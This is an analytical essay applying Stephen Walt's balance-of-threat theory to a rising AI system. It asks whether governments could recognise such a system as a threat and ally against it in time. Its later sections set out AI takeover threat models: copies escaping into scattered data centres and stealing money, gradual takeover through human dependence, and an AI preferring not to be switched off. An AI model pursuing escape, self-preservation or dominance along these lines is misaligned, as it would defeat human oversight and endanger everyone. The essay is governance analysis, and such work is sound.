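# Balance-of-threat theory applied to a rising AI system

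## What balance-of-threat theory claims

Balance-of-threat theory is an international relations theory of how states choose their allies. It claims that states ally against the power they find most threatening, which is often not the strongest one. They judge a threat by the other side's total resources, how near it is, how well it can attack, and what it seems to want. The political scientist Stephen Walt set out the theory in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) and expanded it into a book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987).

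Walt wrote about countries, but his reasoning also bears on whether governments would unite against an AI system whose power was growing, and whether they would do so while they still could. Much depends on how they would judge the system on each of Walt's four measures.

### The puzzle behind the theory

Walt was amending an older idea, balance-of-power theory. His teacher Kenneth Waltz had written its most influential modern version, *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz started from the fact that no government stands above states. Nobody will reliably rescue a state under attack, and a friendly neighbour may have a different ruler in ten years. *Grand Strategy*, a primer from the American think tank Defense Priorities, draws the usual conclusion that a state cannot count on the goodwill of others and has to obtain the power to defend itself.

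Waltz concluded that the strongest state is the one to fear. In a passage that Walt quotes in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988), Waltz wrote that lesser powers with a free choice "flock to the weaker side" because the stronger side threatens them. He added that on the weaker side their partners value them more and they are safer, provided the coalition is strong enough to deter an attacker.

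Cold War alliances did not follow Waltz's reasoning, which implied that the other industrial countries would move towards the weaker Soviet Union. In 1950 the United States produced roughly 40 per cent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, according to *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*. The United States was also far superior at sea and in the air, and it had a clear lead in deliverable atomic weapons. Yet Britain, France, West Germany and Japan allied with Washington, while the Soviet Union's partners were weak states in Eastern Europe and the developing world.

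The pattern persisted into the late 1980s, when Walt was writing. The United States and its allies still had more than three times the national product of the Soviet Union and its allies, and nearly twice the population. The two sides had about the same number of troops, and the Western side spent around 15 per cent more a year on defence. America's own share had shrunk since 1950, but the gap between the coalitions had barely changed, and China's turn towards the West, the largest realignment of the period, had widened it.

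In *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), an interview with the student journal Fletcher Security Review, Walt recalled that as a doctoral student at Berkeley he was bothered by a problem with Waltz's theory. He thought the theory was brilliant, and right as a first approximation. But if states worried only about power, they should have been allying against the United States. He eventually concluded that states balance against threat, and that power is only one ingredient of threat.

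### Balancing and bandwagoning

Balancing means acting to offset a threatening power. A state can balance externally, by allying with others who face the same threat, or internally, by increasing its own military, economic or defensive strength. Britain did both before 1914, building battleships against Germany while settling its colonial quarrels with France and Russia. Walt's definition covers only external balancing because his subject was alliances. Waltz gave more weight to internal balancing and expected two superpowers to rely mainly on their own efforts. This makes the Cold War anomaly a little less puzzling, but it does not explain why the other rich countries chose the side they did.

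Bandwagoning means aligning with the source of danger. In Walt's account, as compiled in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994), the bandwagoning state makes lopsided concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates illegitimate conduct by its new patron. Walt saw two motives for this. A state may hope to appease the dangerous power and divert its attack elsewhere, or it may want a share of the spoils, as when Mussolini declared war on a France that Germany had nearly beaten, or when the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in August 1945.

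Walt's 1985 article gives two reasons why balancing should be the more common response. The first is safety. A state that sides with the dominant power is trusting in "its continued benevolence", and if that benevolence ends, there may be nobody left to help. It is safer to join partners who cannot easily dominate the state, and to do so early, because states risk their survival if they fail to curb a would-be hegemon (a power able to dominate all the others) before it grows too strong. The second reason is that a new member has more influence in the weaker coalition, which needs it more.

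Much policy has depended on which tendency leaders thought was stronger. If states bandwagon, each conquest makes the next one easier and empires grow fast, though they also collapse fast, because a small defeat can set off a wave of defections. If states balance, each conquest provokes more resistance. American officials in the Cold War mostly feared bandwagoning. Dean Acheson told the cabinet in 1947 that the loss of Greece would affect Turkey, Italy, France and the whole of Western Europe, and Dean Rusk later defended the war in Vietnam on the ground that allies would desert an America that broke its word. Walt thought these officials were mistaken and that the mistake was harmful. Would-be conquerors have also harmed themselves by underestimating how readily other states balance. *The Origins of Alliances* recounts that in the decades before 1914 German leaders dismissed the idea of an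 alliance between France and Russia, or an understanding between Britain and Russia, and then brought about both by their own behaviour.

### The four sources of threat

Aggregate power is an actor's total resources, including population, industry, wealth, and technology. The more of them a state has, the more harm it can do. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the American policy of containment, argued in the late 1940s that only a handful of regions could produce modern military power on a large scale, and that the United States had to keep the Soviet Union from gaining control of any it did not already hold. Power can also attract allies, because a rich state can reward its friends. This is one reason Walt did not treat aggregate power as the only source of threat.

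Proximity matters in Walt's theory because force weakens with distance. Armies need supply lines and fleets need ports, so a state worries more about a strong neighbour than about an equally strong power across an ocean. Before the First World War, Germans complained that the British press made too much of their naval building. The Foreign Office replied that Brazil was building ships too, but was a long way off. Kautilya, the ancient Indian writer on statecraft, made the same point when he advised kings to treat their neighbours as enemies and their neighbours' neighbours as friends.

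Offensive capability, which Walt usually calls offensive power, is the ability to threaten another state's territory, sovereignty or core functions without unacceptable losses. It differs from aggregate power because it depends on how a state uses its resources. A large country that spends its money on border fortresses is less alarming than a medium-sized one that spends it on tanks and bombers. Germany's battle fleet is the standard example. Britain had tolerated Germany being the strongest land power in Europe in the 1890s, but a fleet that could contest the North Sea threatened Britain itself and pushed it towards France and Russia.

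Perceived intentions are what others believe, rightly or wrongly, a power means to do. A state with modest resources can provoke wide opposition if its neighbours think it is aggressive. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi had a small population and lacked a powerful army, yet in the 1980s it faced American air strikes, French military action in Chad and economic sanctions from many governments. A strong state, by contrast, can go unopposed for years if others think it is content with what it has.

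These four factors overlap, especially proximity and offensive capability, because a target's distance partly determines whether anyone can attack it. A review in E-International Relations describes a rival theory, by the political scientist Dylan Motin, that includes geography in offensive capability for this reason. The reviewer also notes that perception differs from the other factors in Walt's list. Aggregate power, geography and offensive capability are material facts that an outsider could in principle measure, whereas perceived intentions exist in the minds of the people judging them.

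### The Cold War and the world wars again

The other factors help explain the alliances of the Cold War. The United States was more powerful than the Soviet Union, so balancing against power alone would have led West Germany and Japan to ally with Moscow. But proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions all favoured an alliance with Washington. The Soviet Union was close by, while the United States lay across an ocean. That distance also made the United States a safer ally, because a protector that has to ship its army several thousand miles is poorly placed to annex anybody. Soviet forces were designed for offensive conquest, according to the account Walt gave the Fletcher Security Review, and the Soviet state professed an aggressive ideology.

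Walt found the same imbalance in the coalitions that fought the two world wars. Britain, France and Russia began the First World War with 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia dropped out and the United States joined, the coalition's share rose to 51.7 per cent, more than twice that of the two Central Powers. In the Second World War, the combined defence spending of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union was about four and a half times Germany's. States that cared only about balancing power would not have built coalitions that large. Walt argues that the members agreed that Germany's conduct made it the greater threat, even though it had fewer resources than the alliance against it.

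A defender of Waltz can fairly reply that factory output and budgets are poor measures of fighting power. Germany forced Russia out of the First World War and France out of the Second, and its enemies did not feel comfortably ahead in 1917 or 1941. The figures support Walt's case better at the end of each war than at the start. By the end, the Allies had clearly won, yet they held together until Germany and Japan surrendered unconditionally. A settled view of German and Japanese aims explains this much better than fear of German strength does.

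Some of the people who made these choices explained them in similar terms. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote in a memoir that Britain had no objection in principle to one group of powers predominating in Europe when that made for stability, and turned against such a group only when it became aggressive. This describes balancing against threat, though Grey was defending his record, so his account is not neutral evidence.

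### When states give in

Walt expected states to bandwagon rather than balance under certain conditions, the most important of which is weakness. A weak state adds little to a defensive coalition and may be the first to suffer if it joins one, so it has reason to side with the likely winner. Strong states can change the outcome by taking sides, and they usually balance.

A second condition is a lack of available allies, because a state that would prefer to resist may still come to terms if nobody will stand with it. Finland after 1944 met both conditions. It had lost two wars to the Soviet Union, the Western powers had accepted Soviet predominance in the area, and Finnish leaders reasoned that an alliance with a distant great power would put their country on permanent alert and make it the first to be overrun. Failure to coordinate can have the same effect. Rome had many enemies, but their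 great difficulty in acting together helped it stay dominant for centuries.

The remaining condition is a belief that the threat can be appeased. If leaders think a dangerous power has limited aims, meeting its demands looks less harmful than fighting it. If they think nothing will change its aggression, they expect siding with it only to delay an attack on them. Leaders sometimes misjudge whether a threat can be appeased. Jawaharlal Nehru expected conciliation to secure good relations with China, which he saw as a fellow Asian nation recently freed from foreign interference, but the two countries were at war in 1962.

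Whether states balance also depends on timing. They balance in peacetime and early in a war, while the outcome is in doubt, and join the winning side once it is clear. Walt words these claims cautiously. In a line that Schweller quotes, he writes that weakness, a lack of credible allies or a war that is already decided "may increase somewhat the likelihood of bandwagoning."

### How Walt tested it, and what his critics made of the tests

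The main evidence in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) is a survey of alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979. The region was a demanding test because if fear, ideology or bribery drove alliances anywhere, they should have done so there. Its states were mostly weak and insecure, many shared an ideology in pan-Arabism, and both superpowers were handing out arms and money. The book reports that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, that ideology was a weaker motive, and that neither foreign aid nor political penetration (the use of agents, advisers and propaganda inside another country) was a powerful cause of alignment by itself. Pan-Arabism even divided its followers, because unity under a single leader threatened every other ruler. In 1962 the kings of Jordan and Saudi Arabia allied against Nasser's Egypt, although their families had long been rivals.

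A year after the book, *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* extended the test to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. The Iranian crisis of 1946 is the most telling episode because nearly everything favoured giving in to the Soviet Union. Iran was weak and shared a border with it. Soviet troops had stayed in the north after the American and British forces left, and Moscow backed two breakaway republics, one Azerbaijani and one Kurdish. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, made concessions at first, agreeing to an oil deal and in August offering cabinet seats to three members of the Tudeh, the Iranian communist party. But he had made the oil deal conditional on a full Soviet withdrawal and on the approval of a parliament that was likely to reject it, and later did. On 17 October the Shah ordered him to dismiss the Tudeh ministers. Washington did not announce a sale of military equipment until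 eleven days later, after months of advising the Iranians to rely on the United Nations.

Walt reads this as balancing by a weak state with hardly any promise of help. He says in a note that a number of historians disagree and think the private urging of the American ambassador, George Allen, was crucial to the October decision. If they are right, Iran balanced because it expected an ally after all, which is still consistent with the theory but makes the case much less striking.

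Schweller raises a more general objection. Walt studied only how states respond to a serious external threat, which leaves out states that face no particular threat and join a rising power because they hope to gain by it. Italy did not attack France in 1940 to protect itself from Germany, and Stalin was not mainly seeking protection from Japan in 1945. Schweller writes that alliances come from "appetite as well as fear", and a study limited to threatened states will find a lot of balancing. He is right about the selection, so Walt's evidence supports only the conditional claim that states usually balance against a serious external threat once they perceive one. It shows little about states that perceive no such threat, which by Walt's definitions can neither balance nor bandwagon.

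Other critics have focused on domestic politics. Robert Kaufman argued that democracies balance slowly and badly, using the response to Hitler as his main example. Walt answered that Hitler's aims were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies reacted vigorously after March 1939, when Germany occupied what was left of the Czech lands. Steven David proposed that insecure rulers in poor countries balance against whatever is most likely to remove them from power, which may well be a domestic rival, and will side with a hostile foreign state if that helps. Schweller thinks the theory survives both objections. David's rulers are still balancing against their worst threat, even when that threat is not a foreign state.

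Walt was still defending the theory in 2024, when he gave the Fletcher Security Review three examples. The first was the Gulf War of 1991, when some thirty countries, with a combined economy he put at roughly a hundred times Iraq's, drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The second was Finland and Sweden, which gave up long-standing neutrality to join NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This case is better evidence than the first because it separates power from threat. Russia is weaker than the Soviet Union was, but it had come to look more dangerous and readier to take risks. Finland had accommodated Moscow for decades when it had no good alternative, and it joined NATO once it had one. The third example, the closer cooperation among China's neighbours since Xi Jinping came to power, is less decisive, since China's strength and assertiveness grew together and either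 might explain the reaction. Walt conceded that he was probably not the most objective judge. He has used the same reasoning to explain why no great-power alliance formed against the United States after 1991. When Donald Trump's threats unsettled other governments, Walt (2026) argued in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that their reaction should surprise nobody.

Walt has never assigned weights to the four factors. He does not say how much nearness makes up for a lack of power, or whether a state that scores very high on one factor and low on the other three counts as a threat. This did not matter in the Cold War, because three factors pointed one way and one the other. When the factors split evenly, the theory makes no definite prediction, and the lack of weights contributes to the charge that the theory is circular. In a note to *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*, Walt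 admitted that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but added that a balance of power is too.

### A rising AI system and the question of timing

A rising AI system is an AI system, or many copies of one acting together, that pursues aims of its own and has a growing ability to shape events. A government that uses AI to strengthen its army is instead an ordinary rising state with a new tool, and Walt's theory applies to it without adjustment. The theory is harder to apply when the system itself is the rising power. Such a system might well run as many copies across many countries, owners and devices, with no territory or single seat, in which case it is not obvious what governments would measure or where they would look. People worry that it could eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else, even if they combine. The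 term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) quotes his definition, a level of advantage "sufficient to enable complete world domination", and offers a stricter one, under which the holder has an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

On either definition, an alliance that forms after a system has gained a decisive strategic advantage is useless, which sets the AI case apart from most of Walt's history. The democracies were slow to oppose Hitler and suffered terribly for it, but late balancing worked because Germany could still be beaten in 1939. It would not work against the holder of a decisive strategic advantage. Walt expects states to give in when they are weak and have no ally strong enough to help, and every state would then be in that position at once. Takahashi describes one way out,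 in which governments recognise the danger and conclude treaties that halt such systems before any of them gets that far. He also explains how governments could miss the chance. A small lead in prediction or speed does not bring dominance by itself, because many problems grow harder much faster than computing power can keep up with. But a temporary lead, even one gained by luck, could become permanent if its holder used it to pull further ahead before the others caught up. Governments would have only the period of that temporary lead to see the threat, agree that it was one, and act together.

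## Whether an AI system can be the object of an alliance

Walt based his theory on how governments respond to other governments. Every enemy in his main cases had a capital, an army and a leader, so he did not need to ask what kinds of things states can ally against. That question comes first for a rising AI system, because governments must be able to identify a threat and act on it before they can unite against it.

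### What an alliance needs in an enemy

Walt defines an alliance as security cooperation "between two or more sovereign states" (quoted in Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024, *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*). This restricts who can join an alliance, but not whom or what they can join against. His account of balancing assumes more about the enemy. He wrote that states align to deter the threatening power from attacking "or to defeat it if it does". This requires the enemy to be a single actor that can decide to attack, and others to be able to tell when it has done so. The enemy must also be outside the alliance, and force or the threat of force must be able to stop it.

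A state usually counts as one actor because its government can order an attack, call it off or surrender. German forces stopped fighting in May 1945 because their commanders ordered them to. An AI system may have no equivalent authority. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, then chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a model that could run as millions of copies, each able to work alone or with the others. Copies of one model start out more alike than the citizens of any country, but customers give them different instructions, and companies may train some further for special tasks. An official who saw ten copies misbehave could not easily tell whether they were carrying out a shared plan or had ten separate faults.

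Attribution is already difficult when the attacker is a state. Papageorgiou and colleagues note that digital threats cross borders in ways that make them harder to detect and trace, and they cite a later article in which Walt wrote that how strongly states balance may depend on how certain they are about who the main threat is. With an AI system, even when investigators had traced a cyberattack to a particular model, they would still have to find out whether somebody had told it to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that attacks made with AI may be hard to trace and that this raises the risk of escalation between great powers. A government that mistook an AI system's attack for a rival state's would turn on a country it needed as an ally.

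An alliance also needs an external enemy, and a rising AI system probably would not be one. It would most likely start in one of the countries that would need to ally against it, run by a local company and used by local people. That country's government might regard the system as a national asset, while other governments might regard the country itself as the threat.

Deterrence requires a threat to something the other side values, and a believable promise to spare it if the other side holds back. A system with its own aims would probably prefer not to be switched off, since it could not pursue them afterwards, so governments would have something to threaten. They would also have to convince it that they would leave it running if it behaved, which is difficult if its developer plans to replace it within the year. Defeating it could be simple if it ran in one known data centre. Hendrycks and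 colleagues describe a harder case, in which a system copies itself into scattered data centres and steals money, as North Korea has done, to pay for its expansion. They write that after such an escape "there may be no wrestling back control".

### Three meanings of an AI threat

People who call AI a threat may mean a rival state that AI has made stronger, a single AI system acting for itself, or a large population of AI systems that nobody commands. How well Walt's theory applies depends heavily on which they mean.

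Balance-of-threat theory fits the case of a rival state best, because the enemy is still a government. Papageorgiou and colleagues applied Walt's four factors to China's work on emerging technologies between 2017 and 2023. They judged aggregate power by China's progress in AI, quantum computing and big data, using indicators such as patents, market shares and international rankings. For offensive capability, they looked at military–civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. For intentions, they looked at covert operations, including cyberattacks, espionage, disinformation and the theft of intellectual property. They wrote of the "vanishing importance" of proximity, since a digital threat can come from anywhere. As evidence of balancing, they looked for diplomatic coordination, bans and export controls against Chinese firms, and partnerships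 formed to counter Chinese technology. They concluded that Western states were balancing, but gradually.

Papageorgiou and colleagues call their work a plausibility probe, a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves a proper test, and it should be treated as no more than that. One weakness is that they count a country as balancing when it follows American recommendations against Chinese technology. A government that bans the Chinese telecoms company Huawei may be balancing because it fears Beijing, or it may just be yielding to pressure from Washington, its stronger partner, and the two look the same from outside. Espionage is also a doubtful sign of aggressive intentions, because friendly governments spy on each other too. Extending the theory to a rival's technology therefore removes one of its factors and makes another less clear, but the rest of the theory still works.

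Hendrycks and colleagues list rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and uncontrolled AI systems as separate threats, but their strategy centres on deterrence between states. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and tampering with its training, move on to cyberattacks on its power and cooling, and in the extreme fire missiles at the data centre. Rivals have reason to do this whether or not they think the builder can control the AI, because they would be at the builder's mercy if it could and everybody would be in danger if it couldn't.

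Loss of control therefore matters in this strategy mainly as a reason to threaten the government that is risking it, and nobody tries to deter the AI system. Threatening the government is sensible because it has much to lose and other governments know how to talk to it, but this can only work before a system escapes.

Treating AI as a contest between states also divides Washington and Beijing, the two governments that would most need to cooperate against an AI system acting for itself. Technology alliances against China and threats of sabotage between the two governments both have this effect. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in such a race might accept a more than ten per cent risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind, and they compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

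A single AI system acting for itself is a less familiar enemy, but Walt's factors can still apply to it. It has aims that others can perceive or misperceive, and resources that can grow. Governments would lack the background knowledge they use to judge a state, such as how a neighbour has behaved for decades, what its leaders have said and where its troops are. A new AI system has hardly any history, and its statements are weak evidence because its developers trained it to talk in a certain way.

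The nearest precedent may be a revolutionary government, which outsiders also have to judge without much of a record. *ISIS as Revolutionary State* (Walt, 2015) describes how badly outsiders have misjudged such governments. Austria and Prussia thought revolution had left France vulnerable, but mass conscription soon made France the strongest power in Europe. Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake about Iran in 1980. Walt adds that foreign governments often cannot tell whether the revolution is more dangerous than their own rivals. Revolutionary France survived partly because the monarchies against it distrusted each other and were at first more interested in gaining territory than in restoring the king. The United States and China could easily be just as unsure whether to fear an AI system more than they fear each other.

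Walt's theory fits worst when the AI is a large population of systems with no common command. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how such a population could take over without attacking anyone. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to firms that do. Managers hand over ever larger tasks, people lose the skills to take them back, and eventually nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. This process has no aggressor to warn and no surrender to accept. Perceived intention no longer applies as a factor because the systems share no intentions, and aggregate power becomes a sum over systems that may be competing with each other. Governments could still cooperate by each limiting its own conduct, but the result would look more like a fisheries agreement than an alliance. Walt's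 theory does not predict when states sign such agreements.

In practice, officials might not know whether they faced a single AI spread across many copies with the same aims or a crowd of unrelated systems. The two could look much alike until the copies started to coordinate.

### The alien fleet and the country of geniuses

The idea that a non-human enemy would unite humanity is older than modern AI. Its best-known version is Ronald Reagan's remark to the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987 that he occasionally thought how quickly the world's differences would vanish in the face of an "alien threat from outside this world" (Reagan Library, 1987).

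Amodei's thought experiment is closer to the AI case. He imagines that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as other people. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might be hostile and able to dominate the world. Terrorists might hire its people as mercenaries. A dictator or a company might have built it and might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, and it might change societies too fast for them to cope.

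Amodei thinks a competent official would probably call all this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". But much of his list does not concern an enemy in Walt's sense. The terrorists and the dictator are human enemies with a new tool, and unemployment and rapid change involve no enemy. Only the worry about hostility makes the country itself the threat, and Amodei says its people's motives could be anything from obedient to alien. He also complains that many American policymakers seemed to think there was nothing to worry about at the start of 2026.

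Reagan's aliens are an obvious common enemy because they come from outside every country, and nobody on Earth built them, owns shares in them or expects to command them. Amodei's country of geniuses would have owners, and although he lets it appear "somewhere in the world", a real one would be in a particular place. If it were in Texas, American officials would see an American asset and Chinese officials would see a American weapon, and both would be partly right. It would also arrive gradually, as new versions of a product that people already used, so governments would not all have to choose a side at once.

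People have not always united even against armed outsiders. When Hernán Cortés marched on the Aztec capital in 1519, the Tlaxcalans fought him briefly and then joined him, because the Aztecs were already a powerful enemy of theirs.

After raising the idea of an alien threat, Reagan asked whether an alien force was not "already among us", meaning war and the threat of war. War endangers everybody and has no commander, yet it had not made anyone's differences vanish. In the same speech, Reagan condemned the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and announced an agreement in principle with Moscow to eliminate an entire class of nuclear weapons. The two governments were reducing a shared danger while remaining rivals, which is a better model than an alliance for dealing with AI systems that nobody commands.

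### The case for a coalition

*The Coalition* (2025) makes the most direct use of the alliance frame. The essay comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The team had already drafted an agreement for such a halt, which the United States and China would probably have to lead. The essay responds to critics who often asked why rivals would accept such large sacrifices.

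MIRI defines a defensive coalition as one whose members join to defeat an urgent external threat, and it lists seven in which they had to put aside serious quarrels:

- Athens and Sparta, rivals for leadership in Greece, against Persia in 481–479 BC
- Venice and Spain, rivals in the Mediterranean, against the Ottomans in 1571–1573
- Britain and France, enemies until 1815, against Russia in the Crimean War
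- Russia and Japan, at war nine years earlier, against the Central Powers in the First World War
- the Western democracies and the Soviet Union against the Axis in the Second World War
- the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war, against Japan
- the United States and Iran, and Turkey and the Kurdish forces it calls terrorists, against the Islamic State (ISIS) from 2014 to 2019

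MIRI argues that a threat as serious as the Nazis requires setting aside old grievances, and that superintelligence is at least that serious. It does not see cost as an obstacle, because it expects a halt to be far cheaper than the Second World War, which at its peak took more than 40 per cent of America's annual output. MIRI also distinguishes defence pacts such as NATO, which deter an enemy, from coalitions, which set out to defeat one. It thinks deterrence would fail here because the prize attracts some powerful people so strongly that no threat would stop them. A coalition would therefore have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

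A coalition formed to prevent an AI system from being built would have to treat the companies and governments trying to build it as the enemy, since the system would not exist yet. That makes the plan more practical, because the coalition could inspect and sanction companies and negotiate with governments. But the builders would include citizens of the member states, and perhaps the member states themselves, which was not true of the alliances' enemies when they opposed Persia or Japan.

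The historical cases are also weaker support than they look. MIRI chose coalitions that formed, and even these were incomplete, since Thebes and much of northern Greece ended up on the Persian side. In most of the seven cases, the enemy had already attacked somebody before the coalition formed. Venice and Spain joined forces after the Ottomans had invaded Cyprus. Stalin had a pact with Hitler until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The Chinese parties stopped fighting each other years after Japan had taken Manchuria, and only after two of Chiang Kai-shek's own generals had kidnapped him to force a truce. Rivals who wait for an attack can still win a conventional war, but waiting could be fatal against an AI system.

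MIRI concedes that a reader could reasonably object to the comparison because the threat "isn't clear, external, or actually defeatable". On clarity, it replies that the danger will become plainer with time, and it hopes this will happen early enough to act. On the other two points, it says that a country of geniuses in a data centre is easy to imagine as a hostile foreign power, and that one can imagine defeating it. This reply is thin because it doesn't explain how officials would come to see an AI system that way. MIRI largely assumes that they would. In the scenario it treats as plausible, either Washington or Beijing is already fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has serious doubts about going ahead. The history does support the narrower claim that bitter rivals can cooperate once they agree on a threat.

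A short forum post, *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, starts from Reagan's remark that an alien threat would unite the world, and suggests that strong countries would override the rights of weak ones to keep each other in a coalition against AI. For example, the United States might stop opposing China over Taiwan. Taiwan, which makes the chips the coalition would need to control, would then have more to fear from the coalition than from the AI.

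### An enemy that was not a state

A critic could object that Walt's theory covers only states and so excludes AI systems. The coalition against ISIS is good evidence that states will ally against something other than a state. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Coalition Contributions to Countering the Islamic State*, the American-led military campaign began on 8 August 2014, and some 22 countries joined it. By July 2017 the Global Coalition described itself as the largest in history, with 73 members. Syria became the 90th member, and Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported its formal welcome in February 2026. These totals overstate the effort, since only 26 members had troops in the field in 2017, about 9,000 in all.

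The episode also supports Walt's view that states respond to threat more than to power. Walt estimated that ISIS had perhaps 30,000 reliable troops and an economy about the size of Barbados's. He thought it was too weak to seriously endanger anyone outside its territory, and wanted local forces to contain it patiently with the United States in the background. Governments were reacting to its cruelty, its limitless stated aims and the fear of attacks at home.

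The states opposed to ISIS did not react in unison. Washington and Tehran each wanted ISIS gone but did not want the other to gain influence in Iraq. Turkey worried about Kurdish nationalism, and Saudi Arabia worried about Iran. Walt observed that none of the four had made defeating ISIS its top priority. The coalition won anyway because its members were so much stronger than ISIS that a divided effort was enough. States could not count on the same advantage against a rising AI system.

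ISIS was also an unusually state-like enemy that collected taxes and ran schools. Walt contrasted it with the original al-Qaeda, which had shown little interest in holding territory. *What Would Kennan Do?* (2016), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, separated "Territorial ISIS", the state in Iraq and Syria, from "Political ISIS", the revolutionary movement. Later events supported this distinction. The coalition and its partners had beaten the group in Iraq by 2017 and in Syria by 2019, but coalition troops stayed on to fight its remnants, according to Al-Monitor's *US-led coalition ends mission in Iraq* (2026). When American forces left Iraq in September 2026, the Pentagon declared ISIS defeated "as an organized military threat", according to CBS News' *U.S. military declares end of anti-ISIS Operation Inherent Resolve in Iraq* (2026). Governments had fought the movement more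 by stopping recruits at borders, cutting off money and answering propaganda. An AI system in a few large data centres could be attacked much as the territorial state was, while copies on thousands of scattered machines would be more like the movement.

### Threats from inside

The ISIS case does not settle whether states can ally against something inside their own borders. Steven David's 1991 theory of omnibalancing suggests that they can, because the danger insecure rulers align against is often a coup or rebellion at home. One of his examples is Mengistu Haile Mariam, the Ethiopian ruler who turned to the Soviet Union for help staying in power while he fought separatists in Eritrea.

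Quirk (2014), in *Internal Threat Alliances*, a dissertation that David supervised, applied the idea to American alliances with Colombia and Afghanistan. Quirk found that these worked differently from alliances against foreign enemies. A state facing a foreign army normally either balances or bandwagons. In Colombia and Afghanistan, parts of each government fought the insurgents alongside the Americans while other parts colluded with the insurgents, often because of patronage ties. The United States had to manage many officials with their own interests.

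Something similar could happen with AI. A security ministry might want to restrict a system that the finance ministry, the army and half the country's employers depend on. The government could keep strengthening the system after signing an agreement against it, without anyone having decided to cheat.

Omnibalancing, David's theory that rulers protect themselves before their countries, also explains why leaders might side with the system. *Omnibalancing for all*, an Auburn University dissertation, hypothesizes that a leader who faces threats at home and abroad, and cannot fight both, will appease the lesser one and concentrate on the threat at home. A president who feared losing office might see a powerful AI system as the best protection, and would then have little interest in an alliance against it.

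Mengistu and the governments in Bogotá and Kabul could turn to a stronger state for help. If a dangerous AI system arose in the United States or China, the government there would have no stronger state to turn to, and the only possible partner of comparable strength would be its main rival.

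## Aggregate power and the point at which opposition fails

Walt compared states using existing figures for national product, population, troop numbers and defence budgets, among others, but nobody collects such figures for an AI system. Its closest equivalent to industry is the computing capacity it runs on, and its closest equivalent to population is the number of copies running there. It may also direct money and property, and people and machines may act on its output. All of these are hard to count as the system's own because somebody else normally owns or employs them.

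### What an AI controls and what people spend on it

An AI system controls a resource only if it can use it for its own purposes and keep doing so after the owner objects. Most figures for the size of AI measure the resources people put into it. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and ordinary computing took most of that. Even a data centre that ran only one AI model would be serving its customers' purposes as long as the model did what they asked. Similarly, an AI laboratory's revenue is money that customers pay to a company, and its commitments to buy computing are promises that its executives have made.

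By this test, an AI can direct money and people without controlling either. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and asked workers from a partner firm to fill the shelves. But Anthropic could close the shop at any time, so the money and the labour still counted as Anthropic's.

Control of resources can change hands without the resources moving. In the 1240s the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a corps of slave soldiers, the Mamluks, and a foreign observer would have been right to count them as part of his strength. In 1250, a few months after his death, they killed his son and took over the state. A model that ran a government's logistics and payments could be in a similar position. Its servers would add to the government's power until it stopped obeying, and to its own power afterwards.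 Such a system would have two levels of aggregate power, the little it already controlled and the much larger amount it could take.

National statistics would not record an AI's power separately from a state's. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a paper on the rivalry between the United States and China, proposes treating AI as something that changes the sources of a state's power instead of as a separate capability. Power transition theory, which predicts major wars when a rising challenger draws level with the dominant state, holds that national power comes from population, the economy and political capacity, and AI can act on all three. This is a sensible way to study two governments, but it implies that a rising AI would appear in the data as faster American growth or a more productive Chinese arms industry. Company accounts would also attribute the AI's power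 to others, since they list servers as the company's assets and an AI cannot legally own anything. A foreign ministry that relied on these figures would see America or China rising and would balance against that country instead of the AI.

### How many copies could run at once

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated how large an AI population could be. He assumed that around 2036 someone would build a system able to do any work a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the American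 armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that could run for a year is the number of operations used in training divided by the number one copy uses in a year. If training took 10<sup>30</sup> operations and each copy used 10<sup>14</sup> a second, the result would be about 320 million copies.

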